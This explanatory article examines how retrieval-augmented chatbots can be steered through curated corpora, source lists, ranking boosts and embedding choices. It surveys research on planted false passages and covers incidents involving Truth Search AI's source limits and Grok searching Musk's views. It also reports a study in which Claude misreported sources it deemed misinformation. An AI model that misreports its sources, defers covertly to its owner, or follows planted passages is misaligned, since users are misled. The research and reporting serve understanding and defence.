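# Steering chatbot answers through curated retrieval corpora and search sources

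## How a chatbot finds and uses sources

A large language model can answer questions using only its weights, the numbers set during training. Many chatbots first look up documents and add them to the question before the model writes its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This lets a chatbot handle news that appeared after its training, or a company's private files, and link to its sources. It also gives whoever decides which documents the chatbot retrieves some influence over the answers.

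*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The paper's system joined a text-writing model to a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A system's corpus is the set of documents it can fetch, and its index is the searchable form in which it stores them.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" (2020) reports a test of how much a system's answers depend on the documents it searches. The researchers listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with an index of the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and the leaders came from different years,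 accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. The model's weights were the same in every run, as they are in every kind of steering through retrieval.

Lewis and colleagues described the document store as "human-writable" because a person can change the system's answers by editing text. They counted this as an advantage, and it does make a system easier to keep up to date.

### From the question to the search query

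*Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the question "Should abortion be legal?" as an example of a controversy with no agreed answer. Suppose a user types this question into a chatbot that can search the web.

The model's first output is either an answer or a request to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly from stable knowledge. The abortion question involves both, because the moral arguments are old but the law in a given country may have changed last month. The operator, meaning the company or body that runs the chatbot and controls its retrieval settings, can make searches more or less likely through the system prompt, the standing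 instructions that come before the user's words. It can also cap the number of searches. The operator need not be the model's developer. Trump Media's Truth Search AI, for instance, runs on technology from the search company Perplexity.

When the model searches, it rarely uses the user's exact words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8 for cancer. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send "CHS-114 conference 2025". Saved memories can also shape the query, so two people who ask the same question can trigger different searches. For example, a user who once mentioned being vegan may get a search for vegan restaurants after asking only for restaurants nearby.

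In Google's version, which it calls query fan-out, the model generates several related queries and runs them at once. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, they might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The user mentioned neither herbicides nor chemicals, and the two queries will tend to bring up different publishers. Rewritten queries about "fetal rights" and "abortion bans" would presumably also bring up different publishers, before any ranking has begun. The model's developer and the operator control this step, and users see little of it.

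### Keyword matching and embedding similarity

The retriever now picks candidate passages. It can do so in two ways, and many systems use both.

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives more credit for rare words and corrects for the length of the passage. It misses a passage that makes the same point in different words. Embedding search is meant to catch those. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training has arranged these so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. The score of a document *d* for a query *q* is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

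s(q,d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

Here E is the embedding model. The dot in the numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' magnitudes. A score near 1 means the two texts' lists point in almost the same direction.

OpenAI illustrates the difference, in its guide to its Retrieval API, with the query "When did we go to the moon?"

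| Passage | Keyword score | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence that dates the first Moon landing to July 1969, sharing no word with the query | 0% | 65% |
| A sentence that names Neil Armstrong as the first person to walk there | 27% | 43% |
| A remark about how good a moon cake tasted | 40% | 28% |

Embedding search does not always beat keyword matching. When Lewis and colleagues replaced their embedding retriever with BM25, a keyword-matching method, accuracy on a set of general questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%, but accuracy on a fact-checking task rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.1%. They suggest that keyword matching suits claims full of proper names.

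Neither score measures whether a passage is true or which side it takes. A page that argues for legal abortion and a page that argues against it will both score well on a question about abortion. Which one scores higher can depend on phrasing and on the embedding model, E. The supplier of E therefore influences the result, because replacing E shifts every score in the index even if no document has changed.

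### Reranking, filtering and the top-k

A reranker reorders the candidates. One common design reads the question and the passage together, which is slower than comparing two embeddings computed separately, so systems apply it only to a shortlist. Where keyword and embedding search have each produced a ranked list, the system also has to merge them. OpenAI uses reciprocal rank fusion, which in its usual form gives each passage the score

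w₁/(c + r₁) + w₂/(c + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the passage's positions in the two lists, c is a constant, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. The operator can set the weights, and can also set a minimum score below which passages drop out. By default, OpenAI chooses the ranker in its file-search tool, so an operator who leaves the settings alone has handed that choice to the supplier.

Source lists give coarser control. They name the domains that a system may use (an allowlist) or must not use (a denylist). OpenAI's web search tool accepts up to 100 domains on either kind of list. Its sample code, for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, allows five health sites, including those of the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Anthropic offers both kinds of list but accepts only one per request. Filters can also run before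 ranking. In OpenAI's tool for closed corpora, filters by date, region or file name apply before the search starts, so the tool never scores the files they exclude.

The system keeps only the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, and pastes them into the model's input. OpenAI's file-search defaults allow up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), while Chen and colleagues set k at 3. Their material came from the debate website ProCon.org and covered more than 80 controversial topics, with about 30 passages on each, all arguing for or against. On abortion, for example, about 27 of the 30 passages would never reach the model.

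Even if the 30 passages were split evenly, 15 on each side, and the system picked three at random, all three would come from the same side about 22% of the time. Anyone who can influence the ranking needs to move only a handful of passages to make a one-sided selection the usual result.

Some newer systems add another filter. In recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude writes and runs code that removes irrelevant material from the search results before they enter its input. This saves money on long searches, and it also means that the code Claude writes affects which retrieved text it reads.

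### The answer and its citations

In the original design the model drafted from each passage separately, and the system blended the drafts. Lewis and colleagues wrote this as a weighted sum over the top-k:

P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(d | question) × P(answer | question, d)

A passage that the retriever scored higher counted for more. Later systems dropped the blending. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes the change in a 2021 system, which joined all the passages together so that the model could attend to them at once. In that form the answer is a draw from

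P(answer | question, d₁, …, dₖ)

The answer is a draw because the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the system usually samples from them. The same question with the same passages can therefore produce different wording and occasionally a different emphasis. The model's weights determine the function P, and steering through retrieval changes the passages d₁ to dₖ without changing P. How much the passages change the answer has to be measured, because the model can also answer from what it learned in training.

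Citations come last, and they cover only some of the sources the chatbot selected. OpenAI's inline citations show only the most relevant references, while a separate and often longer "sources" field lists every address the model consulted. Developers can request this list, but the operator decides whether the person asking about abortion sees it. Anthropic attaches up to 150 characters of the cited text to each citation and returns the fuller page content to developers only in encrypted form. A reader can check that a cited page supports a sentence, but the answer doesn't show which passages were ranked too low to be used.

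### Closed corpora and the live web

The process described so far works in two settings. In a closed corpus, an operator uploads a fixed set of documents, such as a firm's customer policies or a party's position papers, and the system can fetch nothing else. The operator both chooses the documents and controls how they are ranked. Outsiders can influence the answers only through documents that the operator chose to copy, as Wikipedia's editors did in the 2020 experiments.

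When a chatbot searches the live web, its corpus is whatever the search index holds, and the operator may own that index or rent it. Google owns its index, and its AI features fetch pages through its ordinary search ranking. A page can appear in Google's AI features only if it is already eligible for normal search results.

Most chatbot companies rent at least part of the search index they use. When ChatGPT's search launched in 2024, OpenAI said it drew on third-party search providers and on material supplied directly by partner publishers. An OpenAI vice-president named Microsoft's Bing as one provider, but Fortune (2024) noted that the company had not named the others. Search Engine Land later reported that OpenAI had also used SerpApi, a firm that scrapes Google's results, which did not match OpenAI's public account of its sources. Huang reports in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's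 AI Search* that Brave, better known for its web browser, sells access to its index to Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere.

Few search indexes are available to rent. Brave (2026) counts three large ones in the West (its own, Google's and Bing's) and notes that Microsoft shut down Bing's public interface for developers in August 2025. Brave benefits commercially from this account, so its claim to be the only viable supplier left deserves some skepticism. Still, if a few indexes supply many chatbots, a page that one index drops or demotes can disappear from several products that appear to compete with each other.

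### Who can change what the model sees

| Who | What they can change | Whose answers it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers | The text of their pages, and whether search crawlers may read them | Any chatbot whose index holds the page |
| Wikipedia editors | The text of articles | Any chatbot that retrieves Wikipedia, live or as a copy |
| Search-index owners | Which pages the index holds, how they rank, and who may rent access | Every chatbot that uses the index |
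| Operators | System prompt, source lists, uploaded files, ranking weights, the size of k | Users of that one product |
| Suppliers of embedding models and rerankers | Which passages count as close to a question | Every product built on the supplier's model |

A publisher's page may influence answers from many chatbots, but it has to rank high enough in search results to be retrieved. Anyone can read the page, and Wikipedia also keeps a public history of every edit. An operator can change its own chatbot's source settings without competing for rank. The change affects only that operator's users, and it is stored in a settings file that outsiders cannot open.

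### Retrieval slanting and open selection

Retrieval slanting means choosing, adding, removing or reordering retrievable sources so that answers favour someone. Taken literally, this definition covers much honest work. For example, a Catholic charity that builds a chatbot on Church documents has chosen sources that favour the Church's view of abortion, but it isn't deceiving users if the chatbot's front page tells them so.

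Choosing a chatbot's sources is open editorial selection if users are told who chose them and on what basis, and covert slanting if they are not. It would be covert slanting to use the charity's corpus in a chatbot that calls itself a neutral guide to the abortion debate. The passages would be the same, and very likely the answers too, but readers would no longer know to discount the answers or ask somebody else.

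Big commercial products don't fully explain how they choose sources. OpenAI tells website owners that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", but nobody could check this. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) describes AI search systems as new gatekeepers of information, and cites interviews in which 21 expert users complained, among other things, that the choice of sources lacked transparency. Vague disclosure is weak evidence of slanting. An operator that favours no one may still be secretive about its ranking because spammers would exploit the details, or vague because nobody has thought to write them down. But an outsider who sees only the answers has trouble telling that operator from one that is hiding a preference.

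The test also applies to people the operator doesn't know. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add doctored text to the corpus through web or encyclopedia pages but cannot tamper with the retriever or the model. Governments and companies that publish websites for chatbots to find are in much the same position. An operator cannot disclose other people's choices if it doesn't know about them, so even if it described its own source policy scrupulously, users would not learn who put those pages there.

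## When retrieved text overrides what the model has learned

A favoured or planted page achieves nothing unless the model uses it. The hard case is a passage that contradicts the model's learned knowledge, meaning what it can say from its weights alone. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and the usual test for it is simple. They ask a model a question without documents, ask again with a passage that contains a wrong answer, and count how often the wrong answer comes back. The most useful figure is the override rate:

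override rate = P(model gives the passage's false answer | model was right without the passage)

The condition after the bar leaves out questions that the model couldn't answer anyway. On those, following the passage is what retrieval is for.

### Early experiments

The first results seemed to contradict each other. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time when a passage disagreed, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to how the two teams made their passages. Longpre's team swapped one name for another and left the rest of the text unchanged, so the surrounding details still fitted the original person. Xie's team used fluent counter-evidence with no such mismatch, which is the kind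 of text anyone trying to mislead a chatbot would write.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured how wrong a passage could be before models stopped following it. They took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the answer in a real reference passage by steps, from slightly wrong to absurd. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the passage's wrong one 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. The models followed the passage less often when the error was larger. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, GPT-4o answered 20 mg on its own (the reference answer was 30 mg). It answered 45 mg when an altered passage gave that figure, but returned to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to switch when they had assigned a lower probability to their first answer.

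### Tests on newer models

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on 14 newer models that could search the web. For 418 factual questions, the researchers rewrote the search results to give a false answer that fitted the surrounding text.

| Kind of false answer | Example: who is the German chancellor? | How often models adopted it |
|---|---|---|
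| Plausible (once true, or easily confused with the truth) | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Fictitious or implausible | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% |
| Unrelated | 11 | 12.6% |

Plausible errors were the most likely to override the models' own answers, as in *ClashEval*. They did so 56.4% of the time on average, but the models also adopted an answer unrelated to the question about one time in eight. Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given doctored search results.

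Stronger models were less susceptible. When the researchers tried GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions, false search results overrode correct answers between 33.3% and 40.0% of the time. Small models do far worse. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) examined 2,350 answers that three small models gave after reading misleading passages. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were right.

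The search test was severe because the researchers could alter any results that came back, while someone who plants false pages on the web will usually have to compete with accurate ones. But the test also suggests that users would seldom notice when a model accepted a false page. When models adopted a falsehood from search or from a code-running tool, only 4.2% of the final answers warned of a conflict. One Gemini model's reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of such search runs, but none of the corresponding answers mentioned it.

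### Confidence and instructions

Jeripity Venkata tested how the model's prior confidence and the wording of the request affect these results. He used 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote a creative work, and put one false sentence before each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence between 97.6% and 99.1% of the time. The models could answer only about half of the questions without it (62% for GPT-5.5), so these rates include many cases where the model had no correct answer to override.

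When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about 85% of the time. The rate was about 71% for the third of the questions about the best-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. Gemini hardly changed. Sources disagree on whether facts that change over time are easier to overturn. Yang and colleagues found that adoption was lowest for facts that never change and highest for facts that change fast, while a 2026 keynote paper, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes models as hardest to persuade on changeable facts.

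Instructions had a much larger effect than confidence. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, the three commercial models followed the false sentence only 6% to 12% of the time. When he told them to answer only from the document, they followed it every time. Operators commonly give a chatbot this second instruction to stop it making things up, but it also removes the model's main defence against a false document.

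A model told to ignore retrieved text would also miss news and corrections. Yang's team tried a milder instruction on six models, asking them to compare search results with what they had learned in training. Adoption of plausible errors fell only from 75.4% to 67.6%, and accuracy with honest results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

### Repetition and order

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 abandoned correct answers more often as the share of wrong passages in the top-k rose. When every passage was wrong, both did so about 56% of the time.

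*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a table of facts swayed models more than attributing it to a second source. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about invented people, places and organisations, so the models had no learned knowledge to draw on. The models generally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media user. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice under the same username, every model came to prefer it. The repeated copy shifted the models' preferences by about 30 percentage points on average, while putting two usernames above a single copy shifted them by only 6.

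Repeated text influenced these models much more than a second source did. If the same is true of today's chatbots, a network of websites carrying the same article would benefit, unless the retrieval system removes duplicates. The experiment used older models such as Llama 3.1 and made them choose between fixed answers, so the size of the effect may be different in today's chatbots. Fine-tuning one small model on paired examples, along with a prompt about credibility, cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2%, which suggests that developers could remove much of it through training.

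The order of the passages also matters. Models tend to favour an option because of its position, so Schuster and colleagues presented each pair in both orders. Models with more position bias tended to show weaker preferences among sources. A reranker that puts a favoured page in the right position may therefore help that page even when rival pages also reach the model.

### What makes a passage convincing

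Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested whether models, like people, judge a web page partly by its references, tone and publisher. They collected real web paragraphs on 238 disputed questions, such as whether aspartame, an artificial sweetener, is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side its answer took. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agrees with it.

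Making a paragraph more relevant to the question raised its win rate, while adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had no effect or lowered it. Starting a paragraph with "The following text is about the question" and then the question gave a substantial boost. The models tested were early ones, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and the link between relevance and winning was weaker for GPT-4. Still, matching a page to a likely question may both make a model more likely to favor it and raise its rank in embedding search, which orders passages by their closeness to the question.

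Wan's team left out web addresses and publishers' names, which do have an effect. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 models each chose one of three articles about the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The experiment covered 3,855 events from the news aggregator AllSides. Most models preferred the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices followed the names. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the skew and sometimes made it worse.

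Some of these preferences are sensible. In another of Khan's tests, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% for computer vision papers. Other preferences look easy to exploit. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle, so the model was responding partly to how the name was written. An impostor with a convincing name might therefore benefit from a real outlet's reputation.

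These results seem to conflict with another finding from Yang's team, who attached source names to their false search results. Models adopted the false answer 72.4% of the time when it was labeled as coming from Wikipedia and 71.1% when it was labeled as coming from X. The results probably differ because Khan and Schuster made models choose between conflicting passages, while the doctored search results mostly offered a single answer. A respected source name seems to help a page when other pages contradict it, but the name makes little difference if selection has already removed those other pages.

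### Curated context as a correction

Models' readiness to follow documents can also make them more accurate. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale of PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The scale runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored each label with

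F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims deserving that label that the model found. They then averaged over the six labels, so that a perfect score is 1.

Without search or supplied text, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, and reasoning models did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Gemini models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, fetched from a database of about 24,000, scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90.

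That result calls for some caution because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the matching summary was among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could do well by copying. The models are also well behind today's. But copying is the main concern when someone slants the database, since a model that scores 0.2 on its own has little knowledge it could use to reject a false verdict. Swapping the verdicts in the database would presumably have misled the models about as effectively as the correct verdicts helped them, although DeVerna's team did not test this.

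*ClashEval* gives a rough measure of how often GPT-4o follows a retrieved passage that contradicts its own answer. The model followed the passage 90.3% of the time when the passage was right and its own answer was wrong, and 60.8% of the time when the reverse was true. The difference of about 30 points reflects the model's ability to tell good passages from bad ones, but most of its deference did not depend on that ability. Laboratory attacks that plant documents in a corpus exploit this deference.

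### False statements, one-sided selections and omissions

Most of these experiments used false statements, but slanting doesn't require any. Suppose that somebody wants a chatbot to make aspartame look dangerous.

Someone trying to steer a chatbot's answers about a product could publish a page claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration has banned it. This kind of slant is the easiest for a model to challenge, because the claim contradicts something the model probably learned. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that less plausible passages left models freer to use their own knowledge when the question called for it. But models sometimes challenge sources when they shouldn't. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would faithfully report sources that opposed them. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then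 misreported it.

A one-sided selection can contain only true statements. One paragraph in Wan's collection describes a large study that found a 13% higher cancer risk among heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners. If the top-k passages were all like this one, they would not contradict anything the model had learned. To correct for the selection, the model would need information about the rest of the evidence and would have to identify the passages as an unfair sample of it. Khan's results indicate that a model's preferences among outlets can also produce a one-sided selection from a balanced set.

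An omission leaves even less to check. Another paragraph in Wan's collection notes that a study of 100,000 French adults could not prove that aspartame caused the extra cancers, and that regulators around the world had authorised the sweetener. If that paragraph isn't among the top-k results, the answer may give the 13% figure without the caveat, even though every sentence matches its source. The model can add the caveat from memory if it learned it and the operator's instructions allow it. One-sided sources therefore don't guarantee a one-sided answer. Truth Search AI, for example, has contradicted Trump. But a model can't fill such gaps from memory when the question is about a firm's internal files or last week's news.

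Omission is also harder for researchers to measure. DeVerna's test includes spotting omissions, because PolitiFact's "Half true" label covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out important details, but its headline scores average over all six labels. Researchers need only the right answer to count false ones, but to count omissions they must first decide what a fair answer would have included, and on a question like abortion people will disagree about that too.

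## How operators slant source lists, ranking and embedding models

An operator can cause such omissions without publishing or editing any text. It can limit which websites a search may return, raise some pages in the ranking, or choose an embedding model that scores those pages higher. Operators also use these settings for ordinary reasons, such as keeping spam out of medical answers, so a setting alone seldom proves a motive.

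### Source lists

Developers usually set a source list in the search request itself. Perplexity's filter accepts up to 20 entries, according to documentation from TanStack, which makes open-source tools for programmers. An entry can be a whole website, part of one, or every address with a given ending, such as .gov. A minus sign before an entry blocks it, but a single request can't allow some sources and block others. LiteLLM, software that connects programmers to many AI services, uses the same format, so in principle an operator can keep its list when it switches search providers.

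An allowlist of 20 sites excludes nearly the whole web, and the pattern soon shows in the citations. A denylist of the same length excludes far less, so the citations still look varied. But if only a dozen outlets have investigated a company, banning them would remove most of its bad press without leaving a pattern for readers to notice.

### Truth Search AI

Trump Media & Technology Group owns the social network Truth Social, and Donald Trump is its largest shareholder. In August 2025 the company launched a public test of Truth Search AI, which runs on Perplexity's technology. eWeek's *Truth Search AI Launches Through Trump Media Partnership With Perplexity* (2025) quotes a Perplexity executive who promised "direct, reliable answers with transparent citations".

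Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* describes a test of those citations, in which reporters put the same seven questions to Truth Social and to Perplexity's public website at about the same time. The questions included why Trump was impeached and whether the new "Naked Gun" film was any good. In all seven Truth Social answers, Fox News was either the most common source or the only one. The other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. Perplexity's own site cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others, and the two sets of sources did not overlap. Most of the answers were similar, though.

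Perplexity said that Truth Social would have set any limits on sources. *New chatbot on Trump’s Truth Social platform keeps contradicting him* (Harwell, 2025) reports that Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, first told the Washington Post that Truth Social had used a "source selection" feature. Dwyer later said that Truth Social had probably used it, but that he couldn't be sure because Perplexity does not see what developers do with its technology. Trump Media did not respond to Axios, and its spokeswoman answered the Post by calling its reporters "irrelevant partisan hacks". The evidence for a source list is therefore indirect, but it is still strong, since a neutral search would hardly rely on Fox News for a question about a comedy film.

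Trump Media did not mention any restriction on sources in its announcement, so the slanting was covert. Users could still see the links, though, and many probably expected Trump's own network to favour friendly outlets.

The answers often contradicted Trump anyway. The chatbot told the Post that tariffs are a tax on Americans and that the 2020 election wasn't stolen. It also disagreed with Trump's post that crime in Washington was "totally out of control", noting that federal agencies had reported substantial declines in violent crime. When asked to name the best president, it said that Barack Obama had the highest favourability among living presidents, citing a Fox News article. Sruti (2025), in *Donald Trump’s Truth Social Has AI Tool That Is Fact Checking*, reported more contradictions in November. Mediaite's *Truth Social’s New AI Tool Hammers Trump Over Tariffs* quotes an answer from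 a test by The Bulwark, a political news site, in which the chatbot said that American businesses and consumers bear most of the cost of tariffs.

The list probably had so little effect on the answers for two reasons. Fox News and the Washington Times publish ordinary news reports as well as opinion, so facts that are awkward for Trump appear on the permitted pages. The model had also learned about tariffs and the 2020 election in training, and could have relied on that knowledge. The press tests can't separate these explanations, and they covered only a few questions, most of them about famous events.

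In *Going Nuclear* (2026), Jem Bartholomew of the *Columbia Journalism Review* describes asking Truth Search AI for the latest on the Iran war. All ten sources it cited were from Fox News. He did not check how the answer differed from other chatbots' answers. Relatively few people would have seen it, since Truth Social had 22.5 million visits in March 2026, while X had 4.4 billion.

### Grok's instructions and searches

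Operators can also use the system prompt to tell the model which sources to prefer. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a filter in the search request removes pages before the model sees them. But an instruction can exclude pages based on what they claim, which a list of domains can't do.

In February 2025, users of X found a new line in the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Under this rule, Grok could ignore a newspaper's articles making that claim and still use its others. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed Grok had briefly avoided such sources. Babuschkin said an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI made the change, believing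 it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. He also said Musk wasn't involved and xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

The wording leaves little doubt about the instruction's purpose. The only evidence that one employee acted alone is xAI's own statement. Users caught the change quickly because xAI let anyone read Grok's system prompt, but a domain filter in the search request would not have appeared there.

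The second incident came in July 2025, when users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, described in *Grok* (2025). He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes similar searches for questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango.

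Willison doubted that xAI had told Grok to do this. The system prompt, which Grok readily repeated, did not mention Musk's views and instructed it to find sources representing all sides of a controversy. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for an opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

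xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok, having no opinion as an AI, had searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

There is good evidence against a deliberate instruction in the prompt, but less evidence about how the habit arose. Two days earlier, xAI had said it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the cause lay at least partly in the weights. xAI had not published a system card, the document in which developers describe a model's training and tests, so outsiders could not tell whether training had rewarded deference to Musk. Grok's search queries determined whose posts it read, even though it had written instructions to be balanced.

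### A small boost in the ranking

A ranking boost can favour a source without excluding any other source by name. Suppose the operator adds a fixed bonus *b* to the retriever's score s(q,d) for each page it favours:

s'(q,d) = s(q,d) + b for favoured pages, and s'(q,d) = s(q,d) for all others

In this example, eight pages score 0.82, 0.81 and so on down to 0.75. The operator favours the three lowest-scoring pages, marked with a dagger, and the model receives the top five (k = 5).

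| Boost b | New scores of the favoured pages | The five pages that reach the model | Favoured pages admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.81†, 0.80, 0.80† | 2 |
| 0.06 | 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.83†, 0.82, 0.82†, 0.81, 0.81† | 3 |

The first favoured page enters the top five once b exceeds 0.01, because it then outscores the page in fifth place. The second needs a boost of more than 0.03 and the third more than 0.05. At b = 0.06, three of the five pages the model reads are favoured pages, and one of them ranks first. Without the boost, the model would have read none of them. If the model read only three pages, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, all three would be favoured pages at a boost of 0.08.

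An operator could get the same order by subtracting *b* from the score of every page it doesn't favour. The two methods give different results only if the system also drops pages below a minimum score.

A small boost is much harder to notice than an allowlist. Adding 0.06 changes nothing when the favoured pages score 0.30 on a question, so the boost works only where those pages already score almost high enough to be retrieved. Anyone who checks the citations will find relevant pages from a mixture of sources. An operator could even boost its own pages, for example if xAI favoured its encyclopedia, Grokipedia.

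A boost can also affect the answer when the model would have received the same pages anyway, because it changes their order. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) estimates how much a biased document sways an answer from each position. For political bias, Llama and Gemma models gave more weight to documents at the start, while a Mistral model gave weight to both early and late ones. Qwen weighted the positions more evenly, so putting a favoured page first should have less effect on its answers.

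During the 2024 US election, Perplexity told Fortune that it prioritised a curated set of fact-checked, non-partisan sources for election questions, and aimed for at least seven or eight sources per query. It did not say whether it searched only a fixed list of sources or ranked preferred sources higher. When the reporter asked why one answer cited the Hindustan Times, an Indian newspaper, Perplexity replied that the paper was an authority on that query and that Google ranked the same article highly. The policy was reasonable for an election, but the reply shows that the term "curated set" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

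Operators may also favor some sources for financial reasons. OpenAI has paid publishers to use their material, though OpenAI executive Adam Fry said in 2024 that partners "won't be automatically given higher priority" in ChatGPT's search. A reporter for Poynter (2024), a journalism institute in Florida, then asked ChatGPT for news from St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. The results left out the state's largest newspapers and included the *New York Post*, *The Sun* and *People*, whose owners all had deals with OpenAI. In the reporter's searches on local politics and elections, most links went to OpenAI's partners.

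Partners could dominate the results without any boost, because they supply material directly while other publishers may block OpenAI's crawlers. One reporter's searches, made just after the product launched, aren't enough to tell whether there was a boost, so they don't show that OpenAI broke its word. Either way, a user looking for local news gets the partners' pages, so a publisher that wants to be cited would have a reason to sign even if the contract promised no placement.

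### Bias in embedding models

An operator who changes the embedding model needs no bonus for favoured pages, and someone who inspected the ranking formula would find nothing unusual.

Embedding models have political leanings even when nobody has tried to add them. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested five embedding models and BM25 on about 17,000 news articles, split equally between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair covering the same story from the same angle. On the minimum wage, for instance, the left-leaning question was about how a rise would help low-paid workers, and the right-leaning one was about lost jobs.

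For the ten articles that came back, the researchers computed

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

Every retriever returned articles that leaned towards the question's side. The score gap between the two questions in a pair averaged 0.023 to 0.045, depending on the retriever. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so even the largest gap amounts to about one swapped article for every four or five pairs. OpenAI's embedding model had the largest gap, nearly twice those of the four open-weight models. Most of the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for partisan vocabulary.

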